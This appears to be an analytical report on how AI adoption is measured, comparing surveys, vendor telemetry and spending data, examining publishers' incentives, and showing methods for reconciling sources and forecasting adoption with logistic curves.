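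The Census Bureau doesn't specify who at a business should answer. Only about 10% of the businesses it contacted for the supplement responded, so even a modest link between using AI and responding would bias the measured adoption rate. If AI-using businesses were 20% more likely to respond than others of the same size and industry, a measured rate of 25% would mean a true rate of about 22%. The measured rate could equally be too low, if the busiest firms use AI most and ignore the survey.

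McKinsey's 89% is the highest of the five rates and the least suitable as a national adoption rate. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations, so a company with two respondents counts twice. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of the respondents work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Of the nearly 1,500 respondents who used AI in their own jobs and gave their role, 44% were top executives.

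The series is also difficult to use for trends because its definition of adoption has changed. In 2017 McKinsey counted only AI in a core part of the business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it counted AI built into at least one process or product. From 2020 it counted adoption in at least one function, and in 2025 and 2026 it counted regular use in at least one function. The latest rate is one point above the previous year's 88%, but a rate that high has little room to rise, so the small increase doesn't mean diffusion has stalled. The share using AI in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%.

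### Why surveys find almost twice as many American users as Microsoft

Surveys of individuals are easier to compare with Microsoft's AI User Share because both count people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked whether people had used ChatGPT.

| Period | Microsoft: any of 19 AI services | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT (Pew) |
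| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 50% used generative AI outside work (Real-Time Population Survey, November) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 62% used generative AI at work or privately (Stanford's collection, May) |

Pew's result is the closest to Microsoft's, but it covers a single chatbot and includes people who tried it once and stopped. It also includes people over 64, who probably use AI less. The other two results cover generative AI in general, and the more recent is almost twice Microsoft's figure.

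Age explains very little of that gap. Microsoft's figure covers people from age 15 and the Real-Time Population Survey covers people from 18, but those aged 15 to 17 make up only about 6% of Microsoft's age group. Even if none of them used AI, including them would lower the survey's 62% only to about 58%.

Survey respondents may also report use that wouldn't appear in Microsoft's logs for the same period. Someone who last opened a chatbot six months ago can truthfully say they use AI if the question sets no time limit. But nearly 90% of users in Stanford's collection say they use AI every week. Counting only weekly users would give about 56%, so occasional users account for roughly six points at most, unless people exaggerate how often they use it.

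The whole gap can't plausibly come from respondents claiming to use AI because it seems modern, since nearly half of those who report using it would have to be wrong. The sample is a more serious concern, because people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others. But Bick and colleagues report that ChatGPT use in the Real-Time Population Survey closely matches use in a survey that recruited people by home address and included those without internet access.

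The definitions also differ, since survey respondents can count an image generator or a specialist app that isn't among Microsoft's 19 services. AI built into other software is less likely to explain the gap, because many people don't notice it and so don't report it. Bick and colleagues give Google's AI-written search summaries as an example, and for this reason they regard their own estimates as a lower bound.

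Devices that Microsoft doesn't observe are probably the largest cause. Microsoft's method would give a total of 33% if about 18% of Americans used AI on computers and the same share used it on phones. To reach 62% with the same share on computers, 54% would have to use AI on phones, three times the share Microsoft assumes. That would be a large error for one assumption, so the Windows data may also undercount computer users, for example in offices that switch off diagnostic data.

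The sources agree much better on relative growth. Microsoft's estimate rose by about 25% between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In the Real-Time Population Survey, use outside work grew by 26% in the year to November 2025 and use at work by 31%. The rises in percentage points differ more, at 6.7 for Microsoft's estimate and 10.4 for the survey's measure of use outside work. A forecaster who starts from a survey's level should therefore apply Microsoft's growth as a percentage, because adding its gain in points would understate the increase.

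## How do the publishers' interests shape the figures?

Apart from official and academic surveys, most figures on the spread of AI come from companies that sell something related to it. A commercial interest is a reason to check a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. The companies also don't all gain from the same impression of how fast AI is spreading.

### What the publishers sell

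Security companies sell tools for controlling AI use, so they benefit if AI seems to be spreading faster than employers can manage. Zscaler wrote in the subtitle of its January 2026 press release that rapid adoption requires organisations to adopt "an AI security platform built on Zero Trust", which is what Zscaler sells. On a page promoting the full report, it asks "Is your enterprise ready for 2026?" after claiming that adoption rose 91%.

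Akamai bought LayerX for its AI usage controls and soon published LayerX's data. In May 2026 it agreed to pay about $205 million for the company and called AI usage control one of the most urgent priorities for security leaders (Akamai, 2026). The price was about 20 times the $10 million or so in annual recurring revenue that Akamai expected LayerX to have at the end of the year, so Akamai probably expected demand to grow quickly. It completed the purchase on 2 July (Akamai, 2026). Five weeks later, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) presented Akamai's report on AI risks, based on LayerX's data, under a banner advertising the acquisition. LayerX had published similar warnings before the sale, so the incentive to publicize AI risks predated the acquisition.

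AI providers gain if AI seems useful and widespread, especially if customers think their own competitors use it more. OpenAI ends the summary of its enterprise report by inviting readers to get in touch about bringing AI into their organisations. It also has a political interest in the figures. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Signals data through its global affairs team in February 2026 and observed that adoption data are "increasingly shaping public narratives". Heavier use also brings providers more revenue. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) quotes Ramp's economist, Kharazian, arguing that Anthropic has an incentive to steer customers towards expensive models.

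Microsoft sells AI services as well as the operating system that supplies its data, so it benefits from high adoption figures. Semrush and Similarweb sell their data, so they benefit if their estimates seem precise and hard to get elsewhere, whether AI use is rising or falling.

Ramp's interest is mixed, because both fast-growing AI bills and evidence that businesses are overpaying make its products for managing AI spending more attractive. It offers a free tool for tracking that spending and a router that sends requests to cheaper models. Surana introduced the tracking tool with examples of waste, including a company that had been losing $10,000 a month by not using the discount for repeated text.

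### How an interest can affect a figure

The simplest way is through the publisher's choice of metric. In its enterprise report, OpenAI cites eightfold growth in messages and 320-fold growth in reasoning tokens per organisation as evidence that customers are using AI more intensively. But ChatGPT Enterprise seats grew about ninefold, so messages per seat fell by about 11%. Because the growth figures are rounded, the actual fall could be anywhere from zero to about a fifth.

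OpenAI instead reports that the average worker sent 30% more messages. Both can be true if a smaller share of seats was in use. If active workers rose about sixfold while seats rose ninefold, that share fell by about a third.

The unit of growth also matters. The same report gives customer growth of more than sixfold in the median industry and a global average of 143%, or 2.4-fold, for paying business customers, but only the sixfold figure appears among its key findings. The two charts presumably count different customers, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

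Averages can give a very different impression from medians. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that the average AI contract reached $1 million this year. At the October median of $16.32 per employee a month, a firm with 100 employees would spend about $19,600 a year on AI.

A publisher can also choose the baseline. On a page promoting its tracking tool, Ramp says its customers' monthly token spending rose 20-fold from June 2025 to June 2026, equivalent to 28% a month. For January 2025 to January 2026, Ramp gives a 13-fold rise. But Kharazian found that AI spending grew by only 1.65% in October 2026, a pace that would add 22% in a year. All three figures may be right, but someone who saw only the promotional page would expect much faster growth. The page seems to date from the summer, so Ramp may have chosen June because it was the latest month available.

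Choosing a subgroup has a similar effect. Zscaler's release highlights "200% AI usage growth in key sectors", although transactions overall rose by 83%. The 200% figure seems to refer to rises of 202% in technology and 184% in education.

Broad definitions can make AI use look larger too. Zscaler counts older machine learning together with generative AI. In the uncorrected release on its investor site, Zscaler says it does this because business AI systems rely on machine-learning models. The corrected release still refers to "AI/ML transactions" but leaves out the explanation.

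Security companies often frame their counts in alarming terms. Zscaler's release reports 410 million violations of data-protection rules tied to ChatGPT, including attempts to share Social Security numbers and medical records. Zscaler doesn't give a violation rate, but its count of 115 billion ChatGPT transactions implies about one violation for every 280 transactions. The rate per prompt would be higher. Some of the attempts may have failed.

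The best-documented allegation of selective publication concerns OpenAI. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED article in which four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One was that of Tom Cunningham, a co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope.

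Gizmodo's example of this research is data on the jobs AI might replace. These accounts all rely on WIRED's reporting and concern AI's effects rather than the number of people using it. They don't show that OpenAI has withheld an adoption figure.

Surprising results can also lead a publisher to revise its method. In *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, Kharazian (2025) explained that Ramp had updated its model a month after reporting an unexpected half-point fall in adoption. The new model captured more API spending and subscriptions, which made the fall smaller, and Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) later gave it as 0.1 points. The update may well have made the index more accurate. One disclosed update doesn't show that Ramp looks for missing payments only after a fall, but a company that did so would make its series drift upwards even if every correction were right.

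There seems to be no documented case of one of these companies ending a series because the results were disappointing. Series also break for other reasons. Anthropic changed its sampling in June 2026, and the Census Bureau, which sells no AI product, dropped its old question.

More often, outsiders can't check the data. OpenAI's downloadable country data cover accounts that individuals generally manage, so nobody can use the data to test the company's claims about business customers. Zscaler doesn't publish counts for a fixed group of customers, and the World Bank can't release the Semrush data behind its country estimates.

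### Openness and unwelcome results

Some publishers make their figures easier to check. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides a guide to its variables and data that anyone may reuse with attribution. OpenAI discloses that Signals excludes people who give their age as under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. Ramp publishes its definitions, and FRED Blog lists 14 Ramp series that anyone can now use.

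Publishers that release more data also expose more of their mistakes. Readers can find the misread column in Zscaler's report only because Zscaler printed the whole table. A publisher that releases one percentage and no counts will seem to make fewer errors.

But a publisher can disclose a bias without taking it into account. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) puts Ramp's 50.4% beside the government's 18.9% in a chart labelled as the share of "U.S. businesses". Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses but still concludes that actual adoption is "likely even higher" than its own figure.

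Results that go against a publisher's interest are more persuasive. Ramp reported a 0.7-point fall in adoption in September 2025, when adoption was flat or down in every industry except technology and restaurants. It has since reported weak spending growth and found no sign of autonomous AI in its data. These results make it unlikely that Ramp publishes only good news about AI, although reports of businesses switching to cheaper models also help promote its router.

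Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the United States is about half the rate found in surveys, which suggests that the company did not choose its method to make AI look as popular as possible.

Reports of uneven adoption are weaker evidence of impartiality. Anthropic has published figures showing how concentrated Claude use is. OpenAI reports that 19% of monthly ChatGPT Enterprise users have never tried data analysis, 14% have never used reasoning and 12% have never used search. But OpenAI also calls the gap between what AI can do and how firms use it "an opportunity for firms", which gives them a reason to buy more.

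OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* (2026) similarly reports that firms at the 95th percentile of usage use 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much in April 2025. "Intelligence" means tokens generated, which OpenAI acknowledges are not a direct measure of business value. The number of messages explains only 36% of the gap. OpenAI attributes most of the rest to more complex work, but models that write longer answers would also widen it.

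### Which distortions cancel in growth rates?

A distortion that multiplies the figure by the same amount at both dates cancels out of the growth rate, like any constant factor in the traffic identity. A distortion that adds a fixed amount changes the measured growth rate. Suppose a company's staff make 100 million AI requests a year and installed software makes another 100 million in the background. If the staff double their requests and the background traffic stays the same, the total rises by only 50%.

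Distortions that change over time are worse than constant ones, because they can look like growth. Ramp's index used data from over 30,000 businesses at launch (Ramp, 2025) and now uses data from more than 85,000, so new customers may account for some of the measured rise. Longer lists of AI products and changes in how much traffic employers block can also distort measured growth. The choice of baseline affects only comparisons over time, so its effect can't cancel out of them.

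Whether the bias from having unusually keen customers cancels depends on how we measure growth.

| | End of 2025 | October 2026 | Rise in points | Proportional rise | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 46.6% | 56.8% | 10.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Census Bureau | about 18% | 25.0% | about 7 | about 39% | about 52% |

Ramp's index grew faster than the Census rate in percentage points but more slowly in proportion. The odds, which are the number of adopters divided by the number of non-adopters, rose by about half in both series. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds grow at a constant rate, so Ramp's customers could be on the same curve as other businesses, but further along. The match may be partly a coincidence, because Ramp measures payment, the Census Bureau measures use, and Ramp's sample has changed.

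### Checks for a vendor figure

Benaich advises readers not to base claims about a whole market on a percentage unless its population, period and definition are clear. Growth figures also need a constant sample and definition. The table applies six checks to Ramp's claim of a 20-fold rise in token spending.

| Check | Question | Ramp's 20-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What is the publisher counting? | Money spent on tokens each month, not users or tasks |
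| Denominator | Whom does the figure cover? | "Ramp customers", but it isn't clear whether it is a total or an average |
| Constant sample | Are the same customers in both periods? | Not stated |
| Constant definition | Did the same products count in both periods? | Not stated |
| Blocked traffic | Does the count include requests that employers stopped? | Unlikely, because a request that never reaches the provider normally costs nothing |
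| Access to data | Can an outsider recalculate the figure? | Not from the promotional page, which gives only the multiple |

The 20-fold figure is good evidence that token spending through Ramp rose sharply, but a forecaster shouldn't use it as a growth rate for American businesses.

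## How can the sources be checked against each other and combined?

The simplest check is to convert two figures into the same unit. Microsoft's latest world figure is that 18.8% of working-age people use AI. There are roughly 5.3 billion people of working age, so that is about 1.0 billion users, fewer than the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI claims for its own products. Analysts can use rough numbers to see which explanations are large enough to account for the gap.

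### Reconciling Microsoft and OpenAI

The table converts OpenAI's count step by step into a figure closer to what Microsoft measures. Only the first row is published, and the other rows rely on rough assumptions.

| Adjustment | Assumption | Users (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count, late September 2026 | – | 1,200 |
| Go back to mid-May | Users grew by 4% a month | 1,010 |
| Leave out people under 15 or over 64 | They are 7% of users | 940 |
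| Count people instead of accounts | 9% of people have a second account | 860 |
| Add people who use OpenAI's products less than weekly | Weekly users are 90% of all users | 950 |
| Add people outside China who use only rival products | One for every ten OpenAI users | 1,050 |

The growth rate fits OpenAI's earlier report of more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025. The 9% comes from Netskope's data on workers who use both company and personal accounts, and the 90% comes from American surveys. The age adjustment is a guess. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT, but the survey is from 2024 and doesn't cover teenagers.

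Microsoft's total also includes China, where ChatGPT isn't officially available. Misra and colleagues estimate that China had more than 195 million AI users in 2025, which leaves about 800 million in the rest of the world. By this estimate, OpenAI's weekly users alone outnumber everyone Microsoft counts outside China by about 250 million.

Second accounts could explain all of that gap only if 43% of people had one. Microsoft's limited data for Russia and Iran can't explain much of it either, because the two countries have only about 150 million working-age people combined. If Microsoft's estimates for both were 20 percentage points too low, correcting them would add 30 million users.

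Phones are a more likely explanation. If people outside China use AI equally often on phones and computers, Microsoft's method implies that about 10% of them use it on each. Raising the phone share to 16% would close the gap. American surveys also suggest that Microsoft's estimate is too low, though the way OpenAI counts users may explain some of the discrepancy.

### Reweighting a customer sample

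Reweighting corrects a sample that has the wrong mix of firms. The analyst calculates the adoption rate for each type of firm, then averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the economy. The table describes an imaginary vendor with 1,000 customers.

| Type of firm | Customers | Share of all firms | Adoption among customers | Adoption among all such firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, technology | 300 | 1% | 80% | 70% |
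| Small, technology | 300 | 9% | 60% | 40% |
| Large, other | 200 | 2% | 50% | 35% |
| Small, other | 200 | 88% | 30% | 12% |

The vendor's raw adoption rate is 58%. Reweighting lowers it to 33.6%, but the true rate is 15.6%. Reweighting corrects for the surplus of large technology firms but not for the difference between the last two columns. A small builder that buys software to manage its spending is probably more willing to buy a chatbot subscription than another firm of the same size and industry. Ramp's construction customers pay for AI far more often than Chase's do, which is probably a real example of this.

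Finer categories help only if they capture what makes customers unusual, such as how much software they bought before AI. An analyst can test the weights by using them to estimate something with a known national rate, such as the share of firms that have a website. If that estimate is far off, the AI estimate probably is too. A close match is weaker evidence, because customers can be typical in how many have websites and still be unusually keen on AI.

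Reweighting also magnifies chance variation. The 200 small non-technology customers in the example represent 88% of the economy's firms, so if 20 more of them adopted AI, the estimated national rate would rise by 8.8 points.

Comparing occupations by their shares of a provider's usage requires adjusting for how many people work in each, as the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* does. For example, computer and mathematical tasks account for about 35% of Claude chats, while computer and mathematical occupations employ 4% of American workers. These figures would suggest that use per worker is almost nine times the average, but the ratio is only a rough guide because not everyone doing these tasks works in those occupations and not all of Claude's users are American.

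### Following the same customers

Tracking a constant set of customers separates changes in behaviour from changes in the sample. Suppose 40 of a vendor's 100 customers use AI in one year. A year later, 44 of those 100 use it, as do 35 of 50 new customers. The vendor's published rate would rise from 40% to 52.7%, although the rate among the original customers rose by only four points.

Customers who leave can bias this method. Suppose instead that 20 of the original 100 leave during the year, and that ten of those 20 had used AI but have since stopped. Among the 80 who stay, the number using AI rises from 30 to 36, or from 37.5% to 45%. Among all 100, it falls from 40 to 36. A vendor should therefore publish how many customers left and their adoption rate before they left.

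Similarly, a vendor that adds 50 AI products to its list should count them in the earlier year too, or leave them out of the comparison.

### Calibrating telemetry to a survey

Calibration takes the level of adoption from a survey and the change since that survey from telemetry. Ramp's index and the Census survey can be used to test this method. At the end of 2025, adoption was 46.6% in Ramp's index and about 18% in the Census survey, so the Census rate was 0.386 times Ramp's. Applying that ratio to Ramp's 56.8% for October 2026 predicts a Census rate of 21.9%, but the actual rate was 25.0%.

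Calibrating the odds works better here, because they rose by about half in both series. This method predicts a Census rate of 24.9%, with a range of 24.2% to 25.5% because the starting figure is rounded. However, the method's success here is only one case, covering ten months.

A correction factor from one country may also fail in another. In late 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey's figure for AI use outside work in the United States was 1.77 times Microsoft's estimate. Multiplying Microsoft's 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates by 1.77 gives 130%. Applying the correction to the odds instead of the percentage keeps the result below 100%, but evidence about phone use in the Emirates would still be missing.

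The survey used for calibration also has errors. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census Bureau's AI supplement received about 117,000 responses, so chance variation in the national rate is small. The low response rate could still bias it.

For the same reason, analysts shouldn't combine surveys and telemetry with the usual weighted average, which gives more weight to estimates with less chance variation. If a survey of 1,000 people gives 50% and logs from a million devices give 33%, the logs get 99.9% of the weight and the average is 33%, even if the logs leave out every phone.

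### Setting bounds when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes two sources cover different parts of AI use, and nobody knows how many people appear in both. The combined share then lies between the larger of the two shares and their sum. If 40% of a company's staff use AI on office computers and 30% use it for work on their phones, between 40% and 70% use it in total. A small survey could narrow this range. If half of the phone users also used AI on an office computer, the total would be 55%.

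Bounds can also rule out an explanation. If Microsoft's 33% for the United States combines about 18% on computers with 18% on phones, the total would be only about 36% even if the two groups didn't overlap at all. Microsoft's assumption about overlap therefore can't explain why surveys find 62%.

### Do survey answers match the logs?

The most direct test of a survey is to compare people's answers with records of what they did. Few studies have done this for AI. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent type of use. Participants underestimated how often they asked chatbots subjective personal questions and overestimated other uses. When they listed one of these other uses among their top three, it was among their bottom three in the logs 40% of the time.

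These errors concern what people use AI for, and everyone in the comparison already used a chatbot. The study is therefore a reason to distrust surveys about what people use AI for, but it can't show how many users say they don't use AI at all.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) studied a narrower use, in which paid participants in an online survey have AI answer it for them. The researchers asked participants whether they had done this and also logged copying and pasting. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 38.8% said yes, and the copy-paste test had already flagged 89.5% of those people. On Prolific, another source of paid participants, nobody said yes.

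The researchers suspect that some Mechanical Turk participants chose answers at random, which can inflate a low adoption rate. If 20% of careful respondents use AI and a tenth of the sample picks yes or no at random, the measured adoption rate will be 23%.

Embarrassment has the opposite effect, leading people to underreport their AI use. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves. The researchers attribute the gap to students' reluctance to admit using AI, but KQED points out that the 30-point difference could also mean that students overestimate their peers' use. The study had no usage logs with which to distinguish between these explanations.

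Workplace studies often lack logs too. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covered 11 teams at a software organisation but had no independent check on how often people used AI, and the interviewer was a member of staff. *Beyond Training* (2025) found that workers often thought they were underusing Microsoft's Copilot, and called for researchers to compare such impressions with usage data.

There is more research on older technologies. *GESIS Surf* (2026), which introduces free software for recording people's browsing over long periods, cites two of the main studies. Scharkow (2016) found that people's reports of how often and how long they used the internet were only weakly related to their logs, and that they tended to overstate their use. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between reported and logged use of digital media. Both results are mainly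 about amounts of use, which are harder to remember than whether you have used something at all. They therefore give more reason to doubt survey figures for hours of AI use than to doubt survey figures for adoption.

A study that linked survey answers to logs for a representative sample would allow a simple correction:

reported rate = true rate × share of users who say yes + (1 − true rate) × share of non-users who say yes

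If the true rate of AI use is 40%, and 85% of users and 5% of non-users say they use AI, the survey's reported rate will be 37%. An analyst who knows the 85% and 5% figures can work backwards to the 40%. Fading embarrassment about using AI could also look like diffusion. If 95% of users said yes, the reported rate would rise to 41% with no change in use.

### Proposals for official statistics

In January 2026 the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed a Generative AI Intensity Index in Brookings' *Counting AI*. AI providers would report how much their models produce, and a statistical agency would combine the totals with surveys. The policy group SeedAI had suggested the idea earlier. Providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit called Normalized Token Equivalents, then break down the totals by customers' industry and users' location. *Counting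 AI* compares the index to GDPNow, an estimate of economic growth that the Atlanta Fed updates as new data arrive.

Such an index would be fast and would place no burden on the firms that use AI. But it would measure intensity, and its results would depend on how it converted one kind of output into another. Suppose a design firm generates 1,000 images and a law firm uses 2 million tokens of text. The law firm is the heavier user by two to one if an image counts as 1,000 tokens, but the design firm is the heavier user by the same ratio if an image counts as 4,000.

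Assigning use to industries is also difficult. If a software company buys 10 billion tokens and uses 9 billion of them to run a product for hospitals, an index based on the customer's industry would count all 10 billion as software use and none as health care use. Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest that a surge of AI use in legal services could give early warning of changes in demand for lawyers. But tokens could also surge because law firms switched to models that write longer reasoning before they answer.

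The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) recommends agreements for AI companies to share data with statistical agencies. It wants to learn which kinds of businesses use AI services, how heavily they use them, and how their employment and productivity change. It also wants the agencies to link the Census Bureau's AI surveys to records that connect employers with their employees.

The American government has taken some preparatory steps. The Labor Department plans an AI Workforce Research Hub with the main statistical agencies, and EIG (2026) reports that two bills in Congress would bring AI measurement together in such a hub. The Census Bureau ran its second AI supplement from November 2025 to February 2026, and the National Academies' website has a summary of the results. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, introduces AI as a separate type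 of asset. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue that economic statistics should also record the tasks people do, because AI changes how businesses work in ways that official data capture poorly.

### Privacy, access and the law

The Brookings and EIG proposals would need different kinds of access. Under the Brookings plan, providers would remove customers' identities and add up the data before sharing them. That protects customers, but the agency couldn't check whether a firm that answered no in the Census survey had a ChatGPT account. To study how AI affects employment at the firms that use it, as EIG wants, an agency would need to match provider records to individual firms.

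The agency could do the matching itself and publish only totals. The Census Bureau already works this way with confidential business data, which a law known as Title 13 protects. It also reviewed the AI supplement for disclosure risks before releasing the results. Providers would still have to establish that privacy laws and their customer contracts allowed them to share the records. They could also refuse, or withdraw later and leave a break in the series.

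Even published totals can reveal a company's confidential sales. If only two AI companies serve banks in a region, each can subtract its own sales from the total to learn the other's. An agency would have to withhold that total or merge it with others. Because a few companies dominate the AI market, this could remove much of the industry and regional detail that makes the index attractive.

Matching would also miss some AI use that employers can't see. A personal account usually isn't linked to an employer, so an agency with full access to OpenAI's records could count a lawyer's private subscription but wouldn't know which firm to attribute it to.

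## What do these data imply for forecasts of AI adoption?

Forecasters usually project adoption by fitting an S-shaped curve to the existing data. The hard part is choosing the curve's ceiling. Two forecasters who agree on every published figure can differ by more than 20 percentage points on adoption in 2031 because they assume different ceilings.

### Fitting a curve to the world series

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025. RYT9 and IT之家 both report 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026. If each figure describes the end of its period, the share rose by 2.5 percentage points in two quarters, or an average of 1.25 points a quarter.

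A logistic curve grows by r × A × (1 − A/K) per quarter, where A is the current level, K is the ceiling and r sets the speed. A forecaster who knows the level A₀ and the quarterly rise s, and who assumes a ceiling, can solve for the speed and then project t quarters ahead:

r = s / (A₀ × (1 − A₀/K))

A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

With a ceiling of 30%, the growth rate r is 1.25 / (18.8 × 0.373) = 0.178, and the projection for 20 quarters ahead is 30 / (1 + 0.596 × e^(−3.56)) = 29.5%. With a ceiling of 80%, r is lower, at 0.087, but the projection for the same quarter is higher, at 50.9%.

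| Assumed ceiling | Second quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 | Second quarter of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.2% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 41.8% |
| 80% | 24.2% | 30.5% | 50.9% |
| None (straight line) | 23.8% | 28.8% | 43.8% |

The projections for 2027 differ by about one percentage point at most, so a one-year forecast hardly depends on the assumed ceiling. By 2028 the curves with 30% and 80% ceilings are four percentage points apart, a gap that would probably be visible in Microsoft's data if Microsoft kept the same method.

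The projection also depends on how the forecaster measures the current pace. A curve with a ceiling of 80% that passes exactly through 16.3% and 18.8%, two quarters apart, reaches 52.5% in 2031. If each figure instead describes the middle of its period, the gap is two and a half quarters and the projection falls to 45.6%. With a ceiling of 30%, the projection is about 29% with either gap.

### Why the data can't fix the ceiling

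Fitting curves to all four of Microsoft's world figures, which range from 15.1% to 18.8%, does little to show where adoption will level off, because a curve with a lower ceiling and a higher speed follows nearly the same early path as one with a higher ceiling and a lower speed. The best-fitting curves with ceilings of 30% and 80% differ by less than 0.1 percentage points on all four dates, and each misses at least one of the actual figures by more than 0.4 points. Five years later, the two curves are 16 points apart.

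Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives a rule of thumb based on tens of thousands of fits to simulated data. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is about 20%. He gives a confidence level of 95%, but the abstract of the original study, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives 90%. Even under those conditions, if the estimated ceiling is 80%, the true ceiling could be anywhere from 64% to 96%.

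We can't tell whether Microsoft's data meet the condition, because that also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 30%, the world passed the halfway point of 15% in 2025. If it is 80%, the halfway point is 40%, which the world would reach in late 2029. *Forecasting* (2020), a handbook of forecasting methods, mentions that some people don't trust any estimate of the final level made before the midpoint. It also shows that cumulative COVID-19 infections in America followed two logistic steps between March and July 2020, so a curve fitted to the first step alone would have missed the second.

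Modis warns that fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling. He compensates by giving extra weight to recent data and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, but his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. The AI series has the opposite problem. Because its growth was slowest at the start, the fit improves slightly as the ceiling rises, so a program would return the highest ceiling it was allowed.

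A forecaster therefore needs outside evidence. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes three approaches for the Bass model, a relative of the logistic curve in which some people adopt a product independently and others imitate them. Forecasters can ask managers for their opinions, borrow parameters from similar products, or use Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values and update it as data arrive. A forecaster who gave equal weight to ceilings of 30%, 50% and 80% would predict 40.7% for 2031 on average. Four data points would barely change those weights, so the prediction would mostly reflect the initial guess.

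Separate ceilings for different regions are easier to judge than one for the world. About a fifth of the people in Microsoft's estimate live in the Global North, so under a world ceiling of 30%, the North could double its share to 60% if the Global South levelled off at about 22%. Whether the South will stop there depends on factors such as internet access and phone use, which a forecaster can study directly.

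Regional forecasts also depend on whether they project growth in percentage points or in percent. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but both regions' shares grew by about 8%. If both regions kept gaining the same number of points, the gap would widen by 0.8 points every half-year, while if they kept growing by the same percentage, it would widen by about that much at first and by more later.

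### Growth rates side by side

The table compares growth in different measures of AI use. The populations and periods differ, so only the large differences mean much.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: requests logged by Zscaler | +83% from 2024 | – |
| Tokens: reasoning tokens per organisation, OpenAI | about 320-fold in a year | – |
| Tokens: Ramp's sample | – | +37% in four weeks to 23 October |
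| Spending: tokens, Ramp | 13-fold, January 2025 to January 2026 | +8.9% in the same four weeks |
| Spending: all AI, Ramp | – | +1.65% in October |
| Users: world, Microsoft | +8%, first half to second half | +15%, second half of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
| Users: American workers | +31% in the year to November | – |
| Adopting firms: Census survey | +68% in the year to September (old question) | about +39%, December to late October |
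| Adopting firms: Ramp customers | – | +22%, December to October |

If a forecaster at the end of 2025 had used Zscaler's 83% as the annual growth rate of adoption, starting from the Census Bureau's 18% of firms, they would have predicted about 30% for late October 2026. The actual rate was 25.0%. The error grows quickly with time. If Microsoft's 18.8% rose by 83% a year, everyone of working age in the world would be using AI by the first half of 2029. Applying the 13-fold growth in token spending to the 18% would give an adoption rate of more than 200% within a year.

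The number of people using AI is only one of several factors in the traffic identity, so traffic can outgrow adoption for years. A forecaster can't correct for this by always discounting traffic or spending growth by the same proportion, because the gap between their growth and adoption growth varies. Spending grew far faster than adoption in 2025, but the two grew at about the same rate in October 2026. That month, Ramp customers' total spending on AI rose by 1.65%, according to Kharazian, while the share of firms paying for AI rose by one percentage point, a relative increase of slightly under 2%.

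Growth at one AI company can also be weak evidence of growth in overall adoption. The share of Ramp customers paying SpaceXAI rose by more than half in October, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Since the share paying any AI company rose by only one percentage point, most of SpaceXAI's new customers must have already been paying for AI or have replaced firms that stopped paying.

### Which quantity does the forecast need?

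| Forecast | Quantity it needs | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Share of a defined population using AI | Surveys for the level, Microsoft's estimates for the trend |
| Revenue | Spending by paying customers, especially the largest | Payment records and company accounts |
| Computing demand | Tokens, computing per token, and training | Providers' records |
| Productivity | Hours of work with AI and how much each hour's output rises | Surveys of hours, experiments and output data |
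| Jobs | Tasks that employers stop paying people to do, and demand for what firms sell | Payrolls and labour-force surveys |

To forecast revenue, one needs data on prices as well as use, because falling prices kept spending growth well below token growth in Ramp's sample. Counting the firms that adopt AI helps little, because revenue depends on a small number of customers.

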